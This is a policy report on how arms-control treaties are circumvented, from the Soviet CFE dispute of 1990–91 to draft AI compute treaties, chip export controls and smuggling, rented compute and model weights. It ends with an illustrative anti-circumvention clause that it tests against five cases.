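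Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. This also reduced how much it would have to destroy, because the treaty based each state's reductions on its holdings at signature. A state with 15,000 tanks and a limit of 10,000 would have to destroy 5,000. If it moved 3,000 out of the area before signing, it would have to destroy only 2,000.

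The move broke no rule, since the treaty counted only equipment inside the area. The drafters had thought of a build-up outside the area, but their remedy was to let other parties withdraw if it posed "an obvious threat to the balance of forces", which was a poor option for governments that wanted to keep the treaty.

The Soviet Union also reassigned some army units to coastal defence and claimed that their equipment, like that of its naval infantry, was outside the limits. The other 21 signatories rejected this claim. It had some basis, because the negotiators' mandate excluded naval forces. But Article III counted all equipment of the limited types in the area, with seven listed exceptions that did not include coastal defence or naval infantry. An American analysis reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists interpreted the mandate as covering equipment permanently based on land,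 whichever service owned it.

The treaty could not enter into force until every signatory had ratified it, and Western governments refused to go ahead with ratification while the dispute lasted. The dispute ended after almost seven months, at a conference of all the parties in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The Soviet government promised to cut its equipment in the area by the amount that its coastal defence and naval infantry units held. It would destroy or convert part of this equipment under the treaty's procedures and withdraw the rest, then destroy or convert as many items outside the area as it had withdrawn. The units also became subject to challenge inspections.

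In return, the Soviet Union kept an exemption for the armoured personnel carriers of its Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. It described its promises as obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty", so it did not have to admit misreading Article III. But the promises were legally binding and would last as long as the treaty. Britain called them "a satisfactory basis for proceeding toward ratification", and twenty other governments made similar statements.

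The Soviet Union separately promised to destroy or convert part of the equipment east of the Urals. This promise was political and not legally binding.

### Why this dispute was settled

American and Soviet ministers worked out the main terms of the settlement in direct talks. The Joint Consultative Group's mandate does not explain the settlement, because the instruction on circumvention was not yet in force. The Group first met on 26 November 1990, but it worked under what the American analysis called a "restricted charter" until July 1992, when the parties began to apply the whole treaty provisionally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group* confirms that until then the Group could consider only its own procedures and questions about the few provisions that the parties already applied.

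The Group was not obviously more effective once it had its full powers. When Russia objected to the limits on its forces in the northern and southern "flank" regions, the parties changed the rule. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022), a 1996 agreement took several Russian districts and one Ukrainian district out of the flank zone, which weakened the limits there. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007, and in March 2015 it announced that it would stop attending the Group's meetings (Felgenhauer, *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*, 2015). Because the Group decided by consensus, it could do little about a party that stopped attending.

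Clear facts helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation either. Moscow did not deny moving the equipment or reassigning the units, so the governments only had to argue about the rules. The facts were just as clear at Thule and Fylingdales, and nobody disputed that American missiles had arrived in Western Europe in 1983, yet neither Soviet complaint led to an agreed settlement.

Western leverage before ratification explains more. Gorbachev wanted the CFE treaty, Western economic help and a summit with Bush, and Washington wanted the dispute settled before the summit. The two presidents signed START I in Moscow less than seven weeks after the Vienna conference. The United States gave up the Minuteman shelters a month before the two sides signed SALT II, which also fits this explanation. But leverage depends on who wants the treaty more. The United States also had an unfinished treaty to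 bargain with when it complained about the SS-19, and it still accepted the missile.

The wording also seems to have mattered. The United States had no agreed rule to cite in the SS-19 case, whereas the Western governments had Article III in 1991. The accusers, the accused and the leverage were the same in both parts of the 1991 settlement, but the West got a binding promise on the naval units, where the treaty text supported its case, and only a political promise on the equipment beyond the Urals, where it did not. The comparison is imperfect, because there was much more equipment beyond the Urals and Western inspectors had no right to go there.

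### How to find out which mattered most

The State Department's summary lists eight American and six Soviet complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission. Historians could add the CFE disputes and record, for each complaint, whether the sides agreed on the facts, whether the text clearly covered the conduct, and whether the complaining government was withholding something the other wanted. They could then compare these answers with the result, counting changes in conduct separately from changes in the rule. If complaints under clear texts failed whenever the complainant had nothing to withhold, that would suggest leverage matters more than wording.

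Such a list would leave out the suspicions that presidents chose not to raise, which may have been the weakest or the most embarrassing. American records of what officials recommended would help fill that gap. Soviet records from the spring of 1991 would be the most direct evidence of why the CFE dispute was settled. If they show that the leadership gave way because the West was withholding ratification, leverage was the main reason. If Soviet lawyers had already advised that the naval claim could not be defended under Article III, the treaty's wording played a larger part. To test whether a forum's mandate matters, historians would need to compare similar complaints from before and after a body gained the power to hear them. The CFE treaty could supply these, because the Joint Consultative Group gained its full mandate in July 1992 while most of the parties stayed the same.

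## Evasion clauses in AI treaty proposals and existing AI rules

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers have drafted several, and some governments have laws that address the same ways of evading limits. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group which argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of such systems, perhaps for decades.

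The draft's central limit is a ban on training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

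Article II of the draft says that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore only have to show how large the training run was, whereas under the Foster criteria for nuclear weapons they must judge a government's purpose.

### Duties concerning non-parties

Article I requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures by other Parties" to prevent development in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, explains that this does not require signatories themselves to enforce the ban on non-parties. The word "or" lets a party comply by not impeding other parties' measures.

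This clause restricts what a party does to protect an outsider from the other parties, whereas most older clauses restrict what a party does for an outsider. China, for example, might breach Article I by vetoing Security Council sanctions against a non-party that was training a huge model, if the sanctions counted as reasonable. Scher and colleagues chose this wording because they thought the NPT's promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" was too weak for a technology that nobody may be allowed to build even once.

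Article I also declares that only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A treaty can't bind states that have not joined, so the parties can enforce this rule on them only by withholding things from them or by force.

Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" against both parties and non-parties, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured strike or treat it as a provocation. But a non-party has made no such promise, and the UN Charter still protects it from attack.

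The draft answers that the Charter's right of self-defence may require pre-emptive action against such a fast threat. Many governments would dispute this, because the article allows such action when the forbidden AI work is under way or imminent, even if no attack is imminent. The article also refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" the agreement, but a state that never accepted the agreement cannot violate it. An accused government could use that error to argue that the article does not apply to it.

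### Chips

The articles on hardware are much closer to ordinary arms control. Under Article VI, no party may sell or transfer AI chips, or the machines that make them, unless the coalition's technical body authorises and tracks the sale. Sales of chips between parties have a presumption of approval, while sales to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State" have a presumption of denial. Parties also need authorisation to send other advanced chips to outsiders.

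The word "entities" covers a company's foreign subsidiary, which the ABM Treaty's ban on transfers to "other States" did not clearly cover. But Article VI sets only a presumption of denial, a licensing rule to which the technical body could make exceptions, while Article I provides, without exception, that non-parties "are denied such access". If a party wanted to supply an ally outside the coalition, it would cite Article VI and its critics would cite Article I.

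Article V deals with chips that parties already own. It requires them to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025. Several provisions address ways around the limit:

- Parties may not split up or hide a group of chips to bring it under the limit, or rotate small groups between sites to defeat monitoring.
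- Chips in different places count as one group if their owners network them to work together.
- Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage their parts without permission.

The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half capacity would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. By the same arithmetic, ten perfectly coordinated groups of this size would reach 10^24 in about ten weeks, which is why the rule on networked chips matters. The draft also forbids research into training methods that would let developers spread a run across many unmonitored sites.

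Taiwan complicates the plan because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors, and Taiwan probably could not join a China-led treaty as a state. If Taiwan counted as an outsider, Article VI would discourage the sale of new chipmaking machines to TSMC. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

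A state could also join the coalition, build a chip industry and then leave. The draft therefore does not presume approval for sales of chipmaking machines, even between parties, and lets the coalition's council cap total chip production. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or permanently disable its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Compliance is doubtful, since a government that has decided to build superintelligence has little reason to keep this promise. Scher and colleagues mention built-in switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

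### Research, training and model weights

The assistance ban, Article VIII, forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share Banned Research" and lists forms of help that include funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and providing chips. Listing examples alongside the general verb "assist" prevents a government from claiming that teaching isn't assistance. Scher and colleagues had in mind a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop its part of the work.

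Unlike the supplier groups' rules, the article does not exempt public information. A party would have to stop its scientists from publishing banned findings, though research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

The ban explicitly covers help with research, but not help with training. Suppose engineers from a party travel to a non-party that already has thousands of chips and train a model there with widely known methods. They would have done no banned research and shipped nothing. Their government might still be in breach of Article I, which forbids parties to "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. That depends on whether a party "permits" what its citizens do abroad. The article on training applies to entities within a party's "jurisdiction", a word the draft does not define. The Chemical Weapons Convention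 avoids the problem by requiring each party's criminal law to cover its citizens abroad.

Model weights are a larger omission. Article VI covers chips and machines, and Article VIII covers research, but neither lists weights among the things a party may not transfer. The reasoning seems to be that parties will no longer create dangerous models, so there will be none to transfer. But by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using these models, and aim only to stop large further training. A company could still lawfully train a model within the limits and give its weights to a non-party, which could then train it further on its own chips.

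### Two other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), an older draft, has stronger rules on model weights. It has each state prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. "Transfer" would naturally include sending someone the weights. The ban on possession would prevent a party from defending its copy by claiming that it had merely received it.

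Miotti's general obligations do not ban assistance or regulate trade with non-parties. A party could send chips and engineers to a non-party as long as it sent no finished model. Parties would have to report suspected developers of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against itself or an ally.

The two drafts also count calculations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. AI developers often train with shorter numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and could argue that these operations do not count. MIRI's draft counts the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by changing the format.

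The third draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article I is almost identical to the one in MIRI's agreement, but the draft gives the decisions to different governments. An international agency would answer to a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. A majority of the council could order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site.

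Under MIRI's agreement, the council initially has two members, the United States and China, and an inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council is faster and better reflects who holds power over AI, and they expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence. But the 15-seat council is the better design for handling a complaint that one of the two is evading the limits through an ally, because the two-member council could do nothing unless the accused country agreed. The SALT commission had the same problem with the SS-19.

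### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign companies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a rule against evasion that does not depend on any foreign government's consent. Article 2 applies the law to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to providers and users based outside the EU if their AI systems' output "is used in the Union".

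Recital 22, part of the Act's introductory explanation, gives preventing circumvention as a reason for the rule on output. It describes a European business that contracts work out to a firm abroad, which uses an AI system that the Act would class as high-risk. For example, a bank in Paris might send its customers' loan applications to a company overseas, which scores them with AI and returns the scores. Without the rule, the bank could avoid the Act's requirements for credit scoring this way.

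The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that the output be used there. A foreign provider that never expected European customers would prefer the recital's wording, but EU courts do not let a recital override the article it explains.

The rule works because the EU controls access to a market that foreign companies want. It has less effect on a company with no customers or assets in Europe, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The Act also regulates how companies build, sell and use AI but does not cap training. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have extra duties, such as assessing serious risks, but may still build them. A treaty like MIRI's would have to prevent the training of a model even if its output never reached Europe, so it could not use the output test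 as its main rule. The test would be useful more narrowly, for stopping companies in party states from buying services that they may not lawfully run at home.

### Whether a coalition is enough

Supporters of a coalition argue that it can succeed without universal membership because few companies can make the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, so a state cut off from these suppliers would find it hard to catch up. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state by offering access to AI services and security guarantees, or by imposing sanctions if those offers failed.

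Advocates of wide membership can cite the same draft in reply. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American–Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before the next country caught up. Companies and researchers who disliked the limits could also move to a country outside the treaty, taking their knowledge with them. Advocates can therefore argue that a treaty without a few rich states that have data centres would mainly move the work elsewhere.

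Scher and colleagues also say that a halt "must extend to all countries", but the two views differ over whether outsiders have to consent. A coalition that controls the supply of chips can restrict a state that refuses to join, but it has less control over a state that bought large numbers of chips before the treaty or can make its own. China's domestic industry already makes some notable AI chips, which is one reason a coalition without China would probably fail.

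A third group doubts that any such ban can work on software. MIRI itself accepts that software is considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 chips outside any monitored facility could then train it in a week. A single invention can also speed up the decline. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

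That is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of so few people. But discoveries can also come from outside the companies, and about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A researcher in a country outside the treaty could lawfully publish a better training method, and developers everywhere could read it. Control over chip supplies would not prevent this, so the research ban needs much wider membership than the chip rules do.

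### Smuggled chips

The United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the rule to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, wherever they receive the chips, so that a buyer could not avoid the rule by using a foreign subsidiary.

Smugglers have still moved large quantities of chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy roughly 5,000. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for 16 chips, 5,000 in one data centre could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that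 had gone on to Malaysia.

We cannot tell from prosecutions how many chips got through, but these cases show that one middleman can move enough hardware to defeat a compute threshold. MIRI's draft would make smuggling harder by tracking each chip from the factory and requiring approval for every transfer, whereas American investigators had to work back from invoices and shipping papers. Tracking new chips would not locate those already smuggled, so the draft relies on intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers to find them.

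### Rented computers

A developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. American export rules mostly concern where the chip goes, so a Chinese company could often lawfully rent chips that it could not buy. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on rented servers containing Nvidia chips. They could carry the finished weights home on hard drives too.

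In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that providers might need a licence if they knew that a customer was training models for weapons or military intelligence. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access generally.

MIRI's draft is more permissive and would let non-parties rent chips inside party states, because inspectors would monitor those chips and could stop an unlawful run. The argument is sound as long as the monitoring works. The draft notes that the coalition could ban non-parties from renting chips or from using AI models over the internet. Such a ban would make it harder to recruit reluctant states, which might value the access.

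### Copied weights

In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Since then, companies have deliberately published the weights of much stronger models. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times MIRI's limit.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a regulation requiring licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit. Published weights were exempt, for much the same reason that the supplier groups exempt public information. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the regulation, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

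### Chips in American–Chinese talks

In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding covers how each country uses AI and does not restrict what either may transfer to others.

The United States and China have discussed chip transfers as a trade question, and the United States has loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he had told President Xi that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. MIRI's draft would have the two countries agree to keep chips from outsiders, but in this case the United States was deciding how many to sell to China.

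In September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms, because listed firms could otherwise buy through subsidiaries. In November, it suspended this rule against evasion for a year as part of a trade truce with China, which suspended some of its own export controls on rare earths.

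## Wording an AI treaty clause and testing it on cases

Washington could suspend its rule on half-owned companies because no treaty required it. A treaty clause against evasion would remove that freedom, so governments would want to know exactly what it forbade before accepting it. The clause below is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It combines wording from older treaties. It assumes limits like those in MIRI's draft: no training run above 10^24 FLOP, and no group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a declared site. As in the launcher example, A is a party to the treaty and C is its ally outside it.

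### The items

> **1.** This Article covers the following items, as defined in Annex 1:
>
> (a) AI chips, the parts made specially for them, and the machines that make either;
>
> (b) the weights of any model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, including altered copies;
>
> (c) code and data specially prepared for training such a model;
>
> (d) research that the treaty body has classed as prohibited;
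>
> (e) remote access to AI chips.
>
> It does not cover anything lawfully published before the treaty entered into force.

A list lets officials and companies see what they have given up, which was the main strength of Article IX of the ABM Treaty. This list includes weights, which Scher and colleagues left out of their transfer rules. The 10^23 FLOP threshold limits what an outsider could gain from an unlisted model. A non-party that received such a model would save at most a tenth of the computing for a run at the treaty's limit, or about ten weeks of work for 16 H100s. A lower threshold would reduce that saving but require licences for many modest commercial models.

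Lists also go out of date, as the SALT negotiators found with cruise missiles. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Miotti would have the parties review the main threshold at least once a year. Annex 1 could use both methods.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes securing the algorithms and data that AI research organisations already hold. It cites the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. The illustrative clause is narrower and restricts research only after the treaty body has classed it as prohibited. A dangerous discovery might therefore circulate for some weeks before it was restricted, but no scientist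 would be prosecuted for an idea that nobody had yet identified as dangerous.

### The people and companies

> **2.** Each Party shall forbid the acts in paragraph 3 to its own agencies, to anyone on its territory, to companies that its nationals or residents control, and to its nationals abroad. It shall punish breaches under its criminal law. An act that a person carries out through software counts as that person's act.

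This paragraph of the clause comes mostly from Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention and is meant to prevent arrangements like the German submarine bureau in The Hague. The convention's rule covers individuals abroad but not foreign subsidiaries, so the clause adds companies under a party's control. It does not define control as half ownership, because an owner could then escape the rule by selling a few shares.

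The sentence on software is meant to cover AI agents that rent computers or move files for their owners. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes building agents that abide by the treaties of the states they act for. Such agents might prevent some breaches, but a government could still run agents that aren't built this way. Making the owner responsible works whichever kind of agent the government runs.

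### The acts

> **3.** No Party shall:
>
> (a) transfer a listed item to anyone in a non-party state, except as paragraphs 5 and 6 allow;
>
> (b) assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do anything this treaty forbids a Party to do, including by hosting, renting, financing, teaching or lending staff;
>
> (c) seek or receive help with anything this treaty forbids a Party to do.
>
> "Transfer" means to move an item to another state or to give anyone else control of it.

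The clause defines "transfer" because the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty still disagree about whether American bombs in Germany count as transferred. The ban on assistance uses the verbs of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, and the examples in the ban follow Scher and colleagues' list of banned research. The clause also bans receiving help, which the ABM Treaty did not.

An assistance ban suits this treaty better than it suits a ceiling on launchers, because the treaty forbids A to carry out any run above 10^24 FLOP. A would therefore breach the clause by helping with such a run in C.

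### Knowledge

> **4.** A person breaches paragraph 3(b) if that person knew that the help would contribute significantly to a forbidden act, or would have known after making the checks in Annex 2. A breach of paragraph 3(a) requires no proof of knowledge.

Paragraph 4 is meant to stop a government from avoiding knowledge of how a buyer will use its exports, as the shared pool for F-35 parts allowed governments to do. Under the illustrative clause, A could not rely on ignorance if a routine check would have revealed the truth. Nor could it excuse itself by claiming that it had helped C only for the sake of the alliance, because its motive would not matter.

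Annex 2 could require a cloud company to identify the customer, the customer's owner and the purpose of any order that would allow more than 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly what 1,200 H100s do in a day on the assumptions Scher and colleagues use. Orders that one owner places through several accounts would count together, so that customers could not avoid the requirement by splitting them.

### Alliance arrangements

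> **5.** Paragraph 3(a) does not apply to the arrangements in Annex 3, which lists the partner, the items and the maximum quantity for each. Each exemption ends three years after this treaty enters into force, unless every Party agrees to renew it. The supplier shall notify the Council of every delivery. No exemption permits help with a training run above the limit.

According to the Federation of American Scientists text, START I's exemption for alliances listed no partners, weapons or quantities and set no end date, so Washington and Moscow could disagree about American help to Britain. Annex 3 would settle such questions before the treaty was signed, and would show smaller states which allies got special treatment.

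START I was stricter about bombers abroad. If either side stationed heavy bombers outside its territory for more than 30 days at a time, it had to inform the other, discuss any ambiguity and, if necessary, provide information to resolve the concern. Notice of each chip delivery to an ally would give the other parties to an AI treaty similar information.

The three-year limit copies the period the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed before it ended trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the convention. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that a fixed date is easy to verify, but that companies can prepare for it and lobby around it. He was discussing the end of a whole agreement, when developers would be preparing to resume training. With an alliance exemption, C would have a reason to buy as many chips as it could before the date, so Annex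 3 needs a maximum quantity as well as a deadline.

### Trade with non-parties

> **6.** A Party may license the transfer of a listed item to a non-party only if its government has accepted in writing the treaty's limits and inspections for that item, and promised not to let anyone pass it on. Remote access needs no such acceptance if the chips are at a declared site in a Party and inspectors monitor their use.

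Paragraph 6 is stricter on non-parties than the Chemical Weapons Convention's certificate for phosgene, because it requires inspections as well as a promise. It refers to "the government there" so that Taiwan could accept the terms without joining as a state.

Several proposals use trade in the same way. "Chips for Peace", a framework published in Lawfare, would have member states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting those commitments. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI similarly argued that a halt could work without universal membership, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect work elsewhere.

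A proposal that eva b posted on the same forum is meant for countries in a weaker position, the middle powers, which do not lead in AI but would suffer if a superpower built superintelligence. They would form a coalition without waiting for wide participation and use trade restrictions to press others to join. The coalition might be restricting the countries that make the chips, the reverse of the usual relationship. For the illustrative clause to work, the coalition would need other kinds of trade to bargain with.

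Trade rules may also fail to stop an outsider from catching up. Finke considers a non-party that obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and begins building sites for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends letting parties withdraw on four months' notice. That would help a party facing a real threat, but also one that had stockpiled chips and wanted to leave. For that reason, *Article XV* of the draft treaty accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires 12 months' notice. A compromise would allow four months' notice but keep the transfer ban in force for 12 months.

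### The general ban and the complaint procedure

> **7.** No Party shall circumvent a limit in this treaty through any other state or person, or in any other manner. A Party does so if it knowingly takes part in an arrangement that brings about what the limit forbids, even if no single step is unlawful.
>
> **8.** A Party may complain to the Council of a breach of this Article, and shall name the limit and the arrangement. The accused Party shall answer in writing within five days. The Council may order an inspection by a majority vote in which neither Party takes part. No Party may use force because of a breach of paragraph 7 alone.

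Paragraph 7 begins like Article XII of SALT II. Suppose A lends C money, sells it thousands of ordinary graphics cards that Annex 1 doesn't list, and pays for a power station beside the building where C installs them. If A knew that C was preparing a forbidden run, the assistance ban would probably cover the loan. The general ban would let B complain about the whole scheme, including the unlisted cards.

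Paragraph 7 includes a definition because Vance refused in 1978 to tell Gromyko what the SALT clause meant. The definition refers to the treaty's limits because a ban on circumventing the treaty's purpose could cover almost any AI project.

The five-day deadline comes from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, whose draft also requires the accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours. If its council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the government give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend sabotage and military strikes. The illustrative clause rules out force when a government has breached only the general ban, because governments will disagree in good faith about what circumvention means, and a disputed reading of a treaty is a poor reason to bomb a data centre.

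The United States and China might reject a majority vote that neither could block. Even without the vote, the duty to answer in writing would be useful, because the Soviet Union stopped its radar activity after it was questioned in private, not by a court.

### Five cases

The wording of the older treaties would give very different results if applied to AI. In the table, D is a third state, and the last column shows what else the wording in the second column would cover or make harder.

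| Case | Wording that covers it | Wording that misses it | Lawful activity also caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| C trains above the limit on chips that A's company runs in C | Nuclear ban treaty: assist "in any way, anyone"; ABM Treaty: no deployment abroad | START I: no transfer, if the company keeps control of the chips | Weather forecasting and hospital records on the same chips, under the ABM wording |
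| A's company sends model weights to a laboratory in C | Miotti's draft: no "transfer" above 10^24 FLOP | ABM Treaty: "technical descriptions or blueprints" | Sending a large medical model to a foreign university |
| A's company rents chips in C and trains above the limit there | Chemical Weapons Convention: criminal law covers citizens abroad | Versailles: no submarines "in Germany" | Little, though lawyers may delay large but lawful jobs |
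| Memory for AI chips goes from A to a factory in D, which sells finished chips to C | Chemical Weapons Convention: no passing on of Schedule 1 items | ABM Treaty: covers only whole components | Memory for scientific computers |
| A's company lends engineers to a developer in C | Chemical Weapons Convention: assist "anyone" | START I: covers only weapons | Teaching and ordinary consulting, if officials read "assist" broadly |

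**Training by an ally.** Suppose the company has 5,000 H100s in C, and C's defence ministry orders a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about a week. Under the illustrative clause, the chips could be in C only if Annex 3 exempted them or C accepted inspections. The company would also have to check such a large order and refuse it. If it accepted, A would be in breach unless its government had forbidden such help and punished the company. If C's soldiers seized the site, A would not be in breach, which is another reason to limit how many chips an ally can have.

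The other parties could not rely on satellites to find the run. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one open study suggests that outsiders can detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though smaller ones may be detectable with more effort. Such a site could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. The model might already exist by the time anyone asked about the run, so the checks on customers matter more here than the inspections.

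The illustrative clause covers weights sent abroad most clearly, because weights are on the list and nobody has to prove what the laboratory in C intended. But a licence system can't recover weights once they have been sent, and it does little about theft. If an intruder steals the weights from A's company, neither A nor the company has transferred anything, and the clause does not require companies to guard their models. The treaty would need a separate article on security.

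The clause deliberately leaves a related gap open. C's laboratory could use A's model over the internet, collect its answers in bulk and train its own model on them. Banning this would mean restricting ordinary use of AI services in every non-party, so the clause applies only if A's company knows that the customer is preparing a forbidden run.

**Training on rented foreign chips.** The company cannot excuse the run by saying it took place outside A, because paragraph 2 applies to the company and its staff abroad. But if it moved its headquarters to C and its engineers became citizens there, A would lose authority over them, though it could still refuse them chips. A government could also borrow the output test from the EU AI Act and ban domestic companies from buying services from a model that is illegal to train at home.

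The provider in C has broken no law. If C ordered a subsidiary of A's company to carry out the run, the subsidiary would have to break either C's law or A's. The Chemical Weapons Convention rarely causes such conflicts because nearly every state has joined it. An AI treaty with a few dozen members would cause them more often.

**Parts through a third state.** Only a few companies make the special memory in AI chips, so few companies would need licences. If D is a party, its factory needs a licence before it sells the finished chips to C. If D is not a party, A may supply the memory only after D's government has accepted inspections and promised not to let anyone pass the memory on. D might break that promise, and A could then do little except stop supplying the memory.

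A joint supply pool like the one for F-35 spares would bring back the problem the British government had. The clause would cover A's deliveries to a pool in a country outside the treaty, but a pool run by several treaty parties could still send chips to an exempt ally that A distrusted. Annex 3 should therefore let each supplier exclude a recipient.

**Engineers on loan.** This is the hardest case to judge fairly. Suppose C's developer tells A's company it is planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the limit, and then quadruples the run after the engineers arrive. The engineers did nothing wrong by going. They would have to stop work once they knew of the change, and A's company would be in breach if it left them there.

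No wording could remove the engineers' knowledge, and they could resign, emigrate and work for C's developer as its own employees. The treaty would then depend on incentives. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. A similar fund could pay AI engineers who lost their jobs because of the treaty.

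### Objections and replies

The objection about open research has a precedent. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Encryption spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) records that Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Model weights, which anyone can copy easily, could also spread despite restrictions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that central control over computing could be used to suppress academic and open-source work, and could favour the largest AI companies.

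The comparison with encryption is strongest for published weights, and the clause exempts those that were already public when the treaty began. It is weaker for new training, because training a large model still takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas anyone could run encryption software on an ordinary computer. The clause also does not restrict research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. But it bans some publication, which would affect many scientists who have no interest in superintelligence.

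American courts might not allow that. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a publication from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. If the United States wanted to ratify the clause, it might have to enforce it mainly through research funding. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and limits on publication.

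Cloud companies would object that the clause threatens ordinary trade, which the American government is promoting. On 16 March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose exports of complete AI packages, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Under the illustrative clause, a company could sell such a package to a non-party only if its government accepted inspections, so the United States would have to persuade those governments to accept inspections or give up some sales.

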